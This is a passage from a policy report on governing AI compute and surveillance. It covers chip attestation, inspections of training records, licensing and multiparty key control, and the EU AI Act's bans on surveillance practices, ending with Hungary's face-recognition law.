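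A regulator who knows that a building is training a model still doesn't know whether the run exceeds 10²⁶ FLOP. Power draw is a poor measure of the run's size because the energy per operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, it could miss hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work, which is possible because hidden work can use a faster number format. One schedule they tested hid at least 41%. The tightest restrictions lowered the limit to about 6%, which is a useful bound, but they require much more than a meter, including letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

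### What a chip can certify

Remote attestation, which lets a chip prove its identity in a location check, could also make the chip's readings trustworthy. When the chip starts, it calculates a short fingerprint of its software, called a hash, and signs it. The regulator compares the hash with a list of approved versions. If the approved software measures power or counts operations, and the chip signs those readings too, the operator cannot alter them without invalidating the signature. As in a location check, a fresh random number in each message prevents the operator from passing off old messages as new.

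The monitoring software that a regulator would need doesn't exist yet, according to Kimpson and colleagues. H100s have internal counters for operations and data transfers, but these counters are meant for debugging and have little protection against tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough.

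Attestation is also weakest against an operator who has the chips in his own building. Shavit (2023) notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that specialists generally expect someone with unlimited physical access to be able to defeat such protections. The operator could also obtain dishonest software with a valid signature if the chipmaker cooperated. An outside group is unlikely to get that cooperation, but a government that regulates the chipmaker can pressure it.

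A perfect attestation would still leave the purpose unknown. The same approved program can translate novels or score citizens' messages for disloyalty.

### Training records that an inspector can check

Shavit's answer to physical tampering is to combine attestation with stored records and surprise visits:

1. At random times, software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory. The operator stores the copy, and the chip keeps a hash of it that the operator cannot change.
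2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for physical tampering and reads the hashes.
4. The developer has to produce a transcript that leads to the weights behind each hash. The inspector tests the transcript without repeating the whole run, which would cost as much as the original.

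An inspector could learn far more from a verified transcript than from a power reading, such as how much compute the training run took, whether the data included instructions for hacking, or how the finished model scores on a test of dangerous abilities.

As in a search for missing chips, the inspector has to find only one chip from the run. If each chip has an independent 1% chance of being checked, and checking any chip used in a forbidden run would reveal the run, then a run on 500 chips has about a 0.7% chance (0.99⁵⁰⁰) of going undetected. At the speed assumed earlier, 500 chips would perform only 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days, about a sixth of the European threshold. Inspection could therefore catch runs much smaller than those the law covers.

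Shavit's own formula allows for the chance that a chip used in the run holds no incriminating copy. In simplified form, the probability of catching the run is

1 − [1 − *q*(1 − e^(−*fT*))]^*s*

where *q* is the share of the operator's chips in the run, *f* is the average number of copies each chip makes per day, *T* is the number of days the inspection covers and *s* is the number of chips inspected. With one copy every ten days and a 30-day period, a chip has a 95% chance of holding at least one. Shavit calculates that an operator with 100,000 H100s would face about 60 chip inspections a year if the inspector wanted a 90% chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, would take about 24,000, because it needs so few chips. To find runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips worldwide, Shavit estimates a staff of about 230 inspectors,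 slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This arithmetic assumes that the inspector chooses the chips. If the operator chooses, he can leave out the 500 that matter, and the inspector will miss the run however many others are checked. Shavit concedes that the scheme covers only chips that the operator lets the inspector monitor. Some chips would be exempt because they do other work, such as climate modelling, and software cannot yet reliably distinguish that work from AI training. Like a chip registry, the scheme therefore needs an independent list of chips and a right of entry, which must cover the exempt chips too. A head of government could defeat the scheme with one order putting a security agency's data centre off limits.

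Researchers have built parts of the record-keeping. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) created a signed log of every training step and replayed random steps to check it. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, their method slowed training by at most 19% and increased memory use by at most 11%. The log can reveal that a developer used undeclared data, which could help to expose a secret loyalty. An inspector can also ask whether a particular text was in the training data, but has to know which text to ask about. The fast version relies on a piece of disguised software that the developer must not be able to forge or modify. Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption, and a company's leaders would have the staff and the motive to try to forge or modify the software.

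### Mass surveillance below the threshold

Suppose a government wants a language model to read 10,000 tokens a day for each of 300 million people. Tokens are words or fragments of words, and 10,000 of them make about 7,500 English words. Suppose also that the model uses 10 billion weights for each token and does 2 FLOP per weight.

300 million × 10,000 = 3 × 10¹² tokens a day

3 × 10¹² × 10¹⁰ × 2 = 6 × 10²² FLOP a day

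A chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second completes about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so the whole job needs about 1,700 chips. This is an illustration rather than an estimate of any real programme, and it leaves out collecting the messages, transcribing speech and writing reports. A model with one billion weights would need about 170 chips, and one with 100 billion would need about 17,000. Even the larger model would need only about half as many chips as the 90-day training run at 10²⁶ FLOP.

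A training threshold wouldn't detect any of these versions. In a year, the 1,700 chips would perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4, but all of it would be inference. Training the model probably wouldn't trigger a report either. At 6 FLOP per weight per token (2 for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass), training 10 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ FLOP, or 6% of the European threshold.

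The government might not have to train a model, because it could download an open-weight model, one whose weights the developer has published, and run it on its own chips. As algorithms improve, a smaller model could do the same reading on fewer chips.

The other monitoring methods would do little better. A chip registry would list 1,700 chips in a building that draws about 2 megawatts, but a bank could own a building like that. A power meter would correctly show that the chips were running inference, and attestation would confirm that they were running an approved program. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for governing inference and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, although commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. Investigators would have a better chance of finding the programme through the phone companies that hand over the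 messages or the officials who read the results.

### The privacy cost of looking closer

An inspector could tell a translation service from a censorship office by reading what people send to the model and what it sends back. But an authority that can read every request to every model has a surveillance system. Monitoring inference is more sensitive than monitoring training because the records contain millions of users' private questions as well as a company's trade secrets.

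Researchers have proposed several ways to limit what inspectors learn. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses only physical readings, not the data or the weights. Shavit would give inspectors hashes where possible and allow companies to send chips to a neutral site, so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by letting a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports a proof about the outcome of training that took about three and a half minutes to prepare, under a minute to produce and less than half a second to check. The method is fast because it evaluates the finished model once instead of verifying every training step. Inspectors also cannot use a proof about one model to learn about another that the company never mentioned.

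Physical readings can expose confidential information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers used signals leaking from hardware to recover a model's design and weights or to reconstruct users' text. A very fast probe might therefore give a dishonest inspector more information than the regulator intended. Their classifier worked almost as well after they reduced the sampling rate 256-fold, so a regulator could require slower sensors. They did not test whether slower sampling would prevent these leaks.

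Methods that protect privacy by ignoring content also cannot show whether a use is legitimate. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from compute governance, partly to protect individuals. An exemption for anyone with fewer than 1,000 chips would spare university laboratories and small companies, but it would also cover the 170-chip version of the surveillance programme.

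## Deciding who may run large AI systems

Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission about a very large model but doesn't need permission to train it. A company can likewise keep operating while an auditor criticises it. Under a licensing system, an authority has to approve a system before it runs. The authority could therefore stop a dangerous system before anyone uses it, but it also gains power over everyone else's computing.

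No jurisdiction appears to require a general licence for training large models. Ansari classes compute licensing as partly deployable today, but the legal examples given, the European threshold and the revoked American order, only require reporting. American export licences do grant permission, but they cover only chips that go abroad and the customers those chips serve. China comes closest to licensing deployment. Since August 2023, a company whose generative AI service could influence public opinion has had to undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm. The same rules require the service's output to uphold "core socialist values", so the assessment is political as well as a check on safety.

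### What a licence has to settle

A legislature first has to choose which activity needs permission. Each choice leaves a different gap.

| What needs a licence | Possible trigger | What a refusal prevents | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owning or operating chips | Number or total speed of the chips | Assembling a large cluster | Abuse by people who already hold a licence |
| Running a data centre | Computing capacity | Opening or expanding the site | What the operator and its customers do inside |
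| A training run | Planned FLOP | Building a new large model | Any use of existing models |
| Deployment | Results of safety tests | Releasing a finished model | Private use by the developer |

The gap in the last row matters most for preventing a seizure of power, because company leaders who want exclusive access to a powerful model do not need to release it.

A country could combine several of these licences. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes a gradual path that starts with companies notifying the government before a large training run. Later, they would have to make a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, as operators of nuclear power plants do. Eventually a regulator might have to approve the run in advance, as regulators already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. A separate approval before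 release would let the regulator demand more tests or further training. Companies that refused oversight could not accumulate the chips for a large run. This would make the rules hard to ignore, but a company in dispute with the regulator could lose its whole business.

The grounds for refusal determine how much discretion the authority has. It is fairly easy to test whether a model gives working instructions for a nerve agent, but a rule against releasing anything contrary to the national interest lets an official refuse almost anyone. Export licences already mix security with industrial policy. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse licences to sell Nvidia's H200 chips to China and began to decide case by case. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), applicants must certify, among other things, that the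 sales will not materially delay American orders or divert chip-making capacity from American customers.

Applicants also need a way to appeal a refusal. If BIS refuses a company an export licence, the company can appeal to a senior official in the Commerce Department, but the 2018 export control law exempts most such decisions from ordinary judicial review. A domestic licence modelled on that law would give refused applicants little protection.

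Delaying a permit can harm a developer as much as refusing it. At the rental price in the GPT-4 estimate, 20,000 idle chips cost about $2.7 million a day. A 60-day wait would cost about $161 million, more than the estimated $105 million for the training run. A hostile authority could ruin a smaller developer without issuing a decision that a court could review. One remedy is to approve applications automatically if the regulator hasn't decided within a fixed period, but a dangerous run might then go ahead because the regulator was overworked.

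The last choice is how to respond when someone breaks the rules. Belfield would halt training runs that break the rules and penalise the developer and the data centre according to their culpability. Halting a run is simple on rented chips, because cloud companies routinely suspend customers' accounts. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators, rather than cloud companies, set the conditions for access, because the companies profit from granting too much. When the offender owns the data centre, officials have to enter it and switch off the machines, unless the chips can shut themselves down.

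### Building the refusal into the chip

Sastry and colleagues called such hardware "highly speculative" in 2024. By April 2026, when Ansari reviewed the field, engineers had produced more detailed designs but few working parts.

The simplest idea is to limit chips' connections. One proposal would restrict traffic between a fixed group of approved chips and any chips outside it to less than 1 gigabyte a second. Suppose a model has 10 billion weights and the chips exchange 2 bytes per weight after each training step. Sending those 20 gigabytes takes at least 20 seconds at the restricted speed. If the calculation in each step takes one second, training becomes 21 times slower.

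But developers can train with fewer exchanges. If the chips in this example exchanged results once every 500 steps, the same 20-second delay would slow training by 4%, although fewer exchanges can make each step less useful. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections. No chip with the proposed restriction exists, and Ansari found no analysis of what speed limit would block the largest training runs while sparing legitimate scientific computing. The restriction would also not affect the 1,700-chip surveillance programme in the earlier example, since each chip could run its own copy of the model.

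A renewable permit would control whether a chip works at all:

1. An authority signs a digital permit for a particular chip, valid for a fixed period or a fixed number of operations.
2. When the chip starts, it checks the signature and consults a clock or counter that its owner cannot reset.
3. If the permit is valid, the chip runs normally.
4. If the permit has expired, the chip stops or slows down. One design would cut its speed to 1%.

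Parts of this system already exist. Nvidia's H100 can check that its start-up software carries a valid signature, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers unlock by paying later. The most detailed design for an off-switch, by Petrie, would spread thousands of small circuits across the chip, each needing a fresh permit to keep working. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's total. Ansari still classes off-switches as needing more research, and a new design would not affect the millions of chips already in use.

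A chip with a six-month permit may keep working for most of six months after the authority decides not to renew the permit. The GPT-4 run would take about 39 days on 20,000 chips, so a group that had just renewed its permits could complete four such runs before they expired. A one-day permit would stop the group sooner, but a failure at the licensing office could then shut down hospitals and banks that use the same chips. Sastry and colleagues also warn that attackers could take over the mechanism and disable computing infrastructure.

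### Foster's operating licence

Representative Bill Foster, a former particle physicist who helped lead the Chip Security Act in the House, has wanted operating permits from the start. Before the bill was introduced in 2025, he told Reuters that it would direct regulators to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the version he and his colleagues introduced called only for a study of the idea. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year. Infobae reports that it would require operators to have a licence for advanced processors and each chip to verify its licence before connecting.

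Foster gave the fullest account of his thinking in *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment*, a talk from soon after the Chip Security Act was introduced. He suggested renewing permits about every six months, with a report on what the owner was doing with the chips. An owner who stopped reporting, he said, would have to explain why at the next renewal. But he acknowledged that Nvidia's public documents are inconsistent about whether a debugging mode can bypass the start-up check, and said exported chips could not be allowed to have one.

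Foster also objected to letting one president decide who may operate chips. He proposed splitting the signing key among six countries that control essential parts of the chip supply chain, so that any four of them could issue a permit. It is not yet clear whether next year's bill will include this arrangement. If the bill required the same licence checks but left the key with the Commerce Secretary, a single administration would still decide who may operate the chips.

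### Five keys, three needed

Splitting a key in this way is a form of multiparty control. The mathematics dates from the 1970s. For a system that needs three of five keys, a designer can choose a curve

*y* = *a* + *bx* + *cx*²

where *a* is the secret signing key. Each holder receives one point on the curve. Any three points determine the curve and therefore *a*, while two points leave every value of *a* possible. In a well-designed system, the holders sign with their separate shares, so that nobody ever has the whole key and can keep a copy.

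Although the cryptography is well established, Ansari found no prototype that applies it to AI training. Designers would still have to decide how to choose the key holders and what to do if one doesn't respond. The holders would also need to know enough about each job to judge it without learning trade secrets.

Suppose a country puts this lock on its largest data centres and the head of government appoints three of the five holders, such as the ministers of defence, commerce and the interior. The other two come from the courts and the opposition. If the ministers are loyal, the head of government can approve any job and block everyone else's, so the lock constrains everyone except the head of government. In the same way, a lock on a company's own data centres would not constrain a chief executive who appointed three of the holders.

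Now suppose the head of government's appointees always obey, and each of the other holders has an independent 20% chance of giving in to pressure.

| Holders the head of government appoints | Further keys needed | Chance of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 49% |
| 1 | 2 | 18% |
| 0 | 3 | 6% |

The 20% figure is only an illustration, and the assumption that holders decide independently is optimistic. In a national emergency, one appeal to patriotism might persuade all of them at once. The formal method of appointment can also be a misleading guide to a holder's independence. If the ruling party controls the legislature, a holder chosen by the legislature may be as obedient as a minister. A company executive whose largest customer is the government may be just as obedient. A head of government who can dismiss holders can eventually gain a majority by removing those who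 refuse.

Requiring more keys makes it harder for a few holders to run a forbidden system but easier for them to deny computing power to others. In a system that needs *k* of *n* keys, any *k* holders can approve a job and any *n* − *k* + 1 can block one. If the country requires four of its five keys instead of three, the chance that a head of government with two appointees can get a job approved falls from 49% to 10%. But those two appointees can now block every job proposed by a rival company or an opposition-run state. A designer therefore has to decide which of the two abuses is worse.

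Sastry and colleagues compare multiparty control to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison also shows the limits of multiparty control. The locks can stop a rogue officer or a thief, but in the United States the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons.

### How a licensing power can be abused

The main objection to licensing is that it creates a power that would-be autocrats would want. Sastry and colleagues note that control over computing is currently fairly widely distributed, and that centralised power has often helped governments suppress dissent and entrench inequality. Under a system of renewable permits, a government could stop a rival from using AI chips just by leaving the rival's renewal application unanswered, whereas without licensing it would have to seize the rival's chips or find a law that the rival had broken.

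Licensing can also protect large companies from competition. Belfield argues that the burden would be light, because only a few companies can afford the largest training runs and each attempts one or two a year. That is true of the fee and the paperwork, but waiting for approval would be harder for a start-up with one product than for an established company that can run other models in the meantime. Established companies can also hire former officials who know how the regulator thinks, and they would have a reason to lobby for conditions that they already meet.

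Governments can also demand something in return for a licence. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that after the Trump administration said it would allow H200 sales to China, Trump announced that 25% would be paid to the United States. Once a government earns money from approvals, it has a reason to approve sales that it would otherwise refuse on security grounds. A government could bargain over domestic permits in the same way, granting them to companies in exchange for providing a ministry with surveillance tools.

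Licensing may still be justified in some cases despite these dangers. Without it, a company's leaders could train and use a system privately, and the government would learn about it too late. But if the likely abuser runs the government, licensing would deny large AI systems to that person's opponents.

### Do the safeguards bind the licensor?

Sastry and colleagues propose several safeguards, including a narrow scope, procedural rights and frequent review. Foster's split key adds shared authority. Each can restrain an ordinary regulator, but a determined head of government would be much harder to restrain.

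A narrow scope may give small opponents the best protection. A newspaper that uses 20 chips to sift leaked documents needs no licence if the law covers only clusters of several thousand. Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to be able to revise thresholds quickly, but a regulator with that power could lower the threshold until the newspaper needed a licence. To guard against this, a statute could let officials raise the threshold themselves but require a legislative vote to lower it. The newspaper's cloud provider might still need a licence, and the government could press the provider to drop the newspaper.

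Procedural rights include public consultation on new rules, protection for whistle-blowers, internal inspectors and judicial review. Many of these depend on officials whom the executive can remove. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. The Supreme Court had already held in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the sole director of a powerful federal agency from dismissal by the president. Under that ruling, the president could also dismiss the head of an American licensing authority led by one person.

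Congress has considered giving itself a say in chip exports. In January 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block an export licence by joint resolution. According to Tom's Hardware, the bill would also cancel existing licences and give Congress 30 days to review new ones. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill and endorsed a post complaining that it would restrict the president.

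The restriction would be weaker than it sounds, because a president can veto a joint resolution and Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. The bill's sponsor, Brian Mast, compared it to the controls on foreign arms sales. Under those controls, Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in 2019, and the Senate failed to override him. Requiring Congress to approve each licence before it takes effect would constrain a president more, but Congress could not handle many applications that way.

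Lawmakers also need to be able to tell the public what they find. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrats on the committees that oversee export controls, read the first H200 licence and warned that it endangered national security. But disclosure restrictions kept them from giving details, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia’s H200 License Stirs Security Concern Among Top Democrats* (2026). Voters therefore could not judge whether the warning was fair.

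Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing the controls at least once a year. A review will not restrain the licensing authority much if the authority conducts it itself. An expiry date on its licensing power would restrain it more, because the power would lapse unless the legislature renewed it. However, this fails if the ruling party has a reliable majority, and it does not restrict government data centres that never needed a licence.

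### Challenges in American courts

The Constitution offers a defence that does not depend on the regulator's goodwill. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that careful regulation can survive challenges under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. It argues that the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. Requiring a licence to train or release weights would then be safer in court than banning the publication of a training method. Academic research has stronger protection, so trying to classify it as secret would probably raise a First Amendment question.

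Courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission before speech. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a film-licensing system and held that a censor must act quickly, bear the burden of proof and submit to prompt judicial review. If judges treated some AI training as speech, they might demand similar protections, which would also make it harder for officials to abuse their power by delaying decisions. The closest precedent on software is inconclusive. In 1999, a federal appeals panel held that licensing rules for exporting encryption source code violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew the opinion for a rehearing and the government relaxed the rules.

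Some advocates go further and claim a constitutional "right to compute", which Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a 'Right to Compute'?* discusses. In 2025, Montana passed a Right to Compute Act, which requires state restrictions on computing to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act could constrain a state licensing requirement, but not a federal one.

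Requiring information for a licence could also lead to lawsuits. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, examines challenges under the First Amendment and the Fourth, which restricts searches. It recommends narrow rules that protect privacy. Elon Musk's company xAI has already sued over a Californian law that requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, xAI cited the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments and later challenged Colorado's AI law too.

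In the Californian case, xAI argued that forcing it to disclose trade secrets amounted to taking them without compensation. On 4 March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law while the case continued, because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets. xAI has appealed, and Lawfare expects the argument to come up again. A company would have a stronger claim if a licence application required details of a training run's size, data and security arrangements instead of a general summary.

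Administrative law may be the more immediate obstacle. An agency cannot create a licence that Congress has not authorised, and lawyers doubt BIS's authority over remote access to chips. This limit protects a president's opponents if the president tries to create a licensing power by decree, but it protects them less if Congress has granted the power in broad terms. Winning in court also helps them only if the executive obeys the judgment.

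### Keys held abroad

If a head of government can capture every domestic licensing body, one answer is to give people in other countries some control over licensing. Under Foster's plan, no country could issue a permit alone. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the nuclear inspectorate, to check national regimes. Under a linked treaty, only countries with certified regimes could import the most advanced chips. This restriction might be easier to enforce than controls on nuclear equipment, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three companies, while each type of controlled nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

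These proposals mainly aim to prevent dangerous training runs and the spread of advanced chips. An agency could certify a country's models as secure while that country's government uses them to track opponents. To prevent that, the treaty would also have to set conditions on domestic surveillance and judicial independence, and many governments would refuse to sign. Any authoritarian members might use their votes to deny chips to a democracy.

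Ansari thinks the main objection to disabling computers remotely is political, because many states would not accept a foreign power being able to switch off theirs. Requiring several countries to agree to a shutdown would reduce that fear, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Sastry and colleagues warn that concentrating AI development in one international organisation could, at worst, help an oppressive government monopolise the technology.

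Foreign key holders would have the least influence over the United States, which designs most of the chips and has many of them on its soil. An American president could order Nvidia to issue software that ignores the foreign keys, or have engineers remove the locks from chips in federal buildings. The other countries could respond by withholding lithography machines and new chips, which would hurt the United States over several years, but the chips already installed would keep working.

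## Banning particular uses of AI for surveillance and control

A surveillance programme that needs only 170 chips would escape most licensing schemes, but a legislature can forbid it whatever hardware it runs on. The law then has to describe the forbidden use clearly enough for a court to recognise it, and someone outside the programme has to discover that use. Article 5 of the EU AI Act, *Prohibited AI practices*, contains one of the most detailed lists of such bans.

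### Banning a technology, a purpose or an effect

A legislature that wants to stop the police from identifying people at opposition rallies could forbid them to have face-recognition software at all. That ban is easy to check, because an inspector only has to find the software, but it also stops the police from using it to look for a missing child.

A legislature could ban the use of AI surveillance for a particular purpose, such as identifying protesters. The police could still use it to search for a missing child, but they could evade the ban by claiming they were looking for a thief in the crowd. The legislature could instead ban surveillance that has a particular effect, such as frightening people away from lawful rallies. The police could not evade that ban by lying about their purpose, but a court would have to determine, usually after the rally, whether people stayed away because of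 the surveillance or for another reason, such as bad weather.

Article 5 mixes these approaches. A 2021 presentation in the archive of the Council of the European Union described the draft bans as "deliberately narrow" to avoid hindering innovation. The final list is longer than the one the European Commission first proposed, as *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains, and some bans became broader. For example, the draft banned social scoring only by public authorities, while the final text also covers companies.

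### The practices that Article 5 bans

| Practice | What the ban covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and are likely to cause significant harm | Persuasion that causes no significant harm |
| Exploiting vulnerability | Distorting behaviour by exploiting age, disability or a social or economic situation, again with significant harm | Other weaknesses, such as grief |
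| Social scoring | Rating people over time by their behaviour or personality, then treating them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did | Relevant and proportionate scoring, such as a credit check based on unpaid debts |
| Predicting crime | Judging from a profile or personality traits alone whether someone will offend | Helping a human assess someone's part in a crime from objective facts |
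| Scraping faces | Building face databases by collecting images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Collecting pictures of a particular suspect |
| Emotion recognition | Inferring the emotions of people at work or in education | Medical and safety uses, and use on suspects or travellers |
| Sorting by sensitive traits | Using biometric data to infer race, politics, union membership, religion, sex life or sexual orientation | Labelling lawfully acquired data, and some police work |
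| Live face recognition | Police use in public places | Three exceptions, use after the event, and use by shops |

The ban on predicting crime applies to risk assessments "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on personality traits. A police force that added one recorded theft to a profile of someone's age, address and friends could argue that the ban didn't apply because its assessment was no longer based solely on profiling.

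The ban on scraping is firmer. It forbids anyone to sell or use AI to "create or expand facial recognition databases through the untargeted scraping of facial images", with no exception for the police or for a good purpose. However, it covers only databases built or expanded by scraping, so it doesn't stop a government that already holds a passport photograph of nearly every adult from building a database with those photographs.

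The ban on manipulation is harder to apply to politics because it requires significant harm. Simont Braun's *Boundaries Of AI* (2026) gives examples from the Commission's non-binding guidelines, such as a game that monitors children's behaviour and uses personalised rewards to keep them addicted. Doctors and teachers could testify to that harm. But if a ministry's chatbot quietly discouraged opposition supporters from voting, a lawyer would have to persuade a court that they had suffered significant harm, individually or as a group.

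The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added two bans that took effect on 2 December 2026, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. A company breaks these bans if it sells a system for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the company hasn't taken adequate precautions. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) suggests that a company relying only on its terms of use would struggle to show that its precautions were adequate. The surveillance bans do not explicitly place a similar duty on the maker of a general-purpose chatbot that a customer turns into a social-scoring system.

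### When the police may use live face recognition

The police may use live face recognition in public only if it is strictly necessary for one of three aims:

- finding particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a real threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding a suspect in one of a list of serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison.

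These exceptions apply only in a country that has passed its own law allowing them, and that law can allow fewer uses than the Act does. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. A court or an independent authority must then approve each use, with limits on the time, the place and the people sought. The police must also notify the national data-protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which checks products against EU rules, of the use. These authorities send yearly figures to the Commission, which publishes them in combined form.

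In an urgent case, the police can start before asking for approval, but they must ask within 24 hours. If the judge refuses, they must stop and delete the data and results. But a protest march may last only an afternoon, so the police could scan the whole crowd before a judge saw the request. Deleting the matches afterwards would not undo an arrest or reassure people who had gone home when they saw the cameras.

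Prior approval by an independent authority also gives little protection if the head of government chooses and dismisses its members, as with the key holders in the data-centre example.

*Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the restrictions on police biometrics rest on the EU's powers over data protection, whereas most of Article 5 rests on its powers over the internal market. As a result, the police restrictions do not bind Denmark, which has opted out of EU justice policy, and bind Ireland only in part.

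The AI Act has weaker rules for face recognition on recordings than for live face recognition. Police who search recordings for a suspect must get approval within 48 hours, except when they are first identifying a possible suspect from facts linked to the offence, and they may not search indiscriminately. But these duties belong to the Act's rules on high-risk systems, which the Omnibus postponed from August 2026 to December 2027. Until then, the Act requires police to get a judge's approval to scan a crowd live, but not to film the crowd and run the same software the next day. Data-protection law still applies in both cases.

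### The exemption for military and security uses

A national-security exemption excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law. Paragraph 3 of the AI Act's *Article 2 Scope* exempts systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever uses them, so it covers a private contractor as well as an intelligence service. DLA Piper (2025) notes that the exemption also applies to the practices banned in Article 5.

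The Act's introductory text, reproduced by DATUREX, exempts a system sold for civilian or police work when someone uses it for national security. An interior security agency could therefore buy the same face-recognition product as the police and use it to identify people at an opposition rally. If the agency described the rally as a threat to national security and used the results for nothing else, the Act would not require a judge's approval, registration or a yearly report.

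The word "exclusively" provides some protection. If the agency gave names to the police so they could fine people for blocking a road, the use would no longer be exclusively for national security. But Verfassungsblog, a site on constitutional law, points out that national security is hard to distinguish in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. The agency makes that distinction first, and a court can review it only if someone learns of the scanning and sues.

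Other laws may still apply. In 2020, the EU's Court of Justice held that a government that made phone companies hand over customers' data could not escape EU privacy law simply by citing national security. A court might someday read the AI Act's exemption just as narrowly, although the wording "regardless of the type of entity" makes that harder. A country's own laws may also restrain its police and intelligence agencies. In the United States, how far they do so depends on the agency.

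### Penalties and enforcement

The maximum fine for breaking Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines* stresses that these are ceilings and the actual fine depends on the case.

Each member state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. Even where fines are allowed, fining an interior ministry moves money from one public account to another. An order to stop, the deletion of data or a court's refusal to accept the evidence would probably matter more to a government body than a fine.

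Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the market surveillance authority. The introductory text published by the Council of the European Union says that the authorities overseeing police biometrics should act with complete independence and have access to all the personal data involved. It also extends EU protection for whistle-blowers to people who report breaches. The Act creates no right to compensation, so someone the police scanned unlawfully would have to sue under other laws.

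The EU AI Act's original bans took effect on 2 February 2025, and authorities could fine violators from 2 August. About a year after the bans began, Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It described enforcement as highly scattered, with some countries splitting responsibility for the bans among several authorities.

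In August 2026, the Commission's AI Office gained powers to investigate and fine companies that make general-purpose models, the category to which the EU's training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), national authorities remain responsible for most other systems, which would include police cameras. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into sexualised images made with Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. No authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5 by early December 2026. This may be because companies are complying, authorities are not looking, or investigations are still secret.

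### Hungary's law on banned assemblies

In March 2025, under Prime Minister Viktor Orbán, Hungary's parliament passed three amendments within 24 hours and without public debate, according to the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union's *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act*. The amendments let the police ban assemblies that broke a 2021 law against "promoting" homosexuality or gender change to minors, which in practice meant Pride marches. Attending a banned assembly became a petty offence. In a note that month, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), a human-rights group, warned that the police would be able to use face recognition to identify suspects in any petty offence. According to a November submission by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2025), the authorities could also collect the fines as taxes, without giving people an effective way to challenge them.

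Whether the law broke Article 5 depends first on how quickly the recognition takes place. A Commission spokesperson called this the deciding factor, according to Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*. Under the Hungarian procedure, the police send a still image to a state forensic institute, which compares it with a database. That sounds like recognition after the event, but *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary*, from the digital-rights network EDRi, argues that the system can work in near real time and should count as live.

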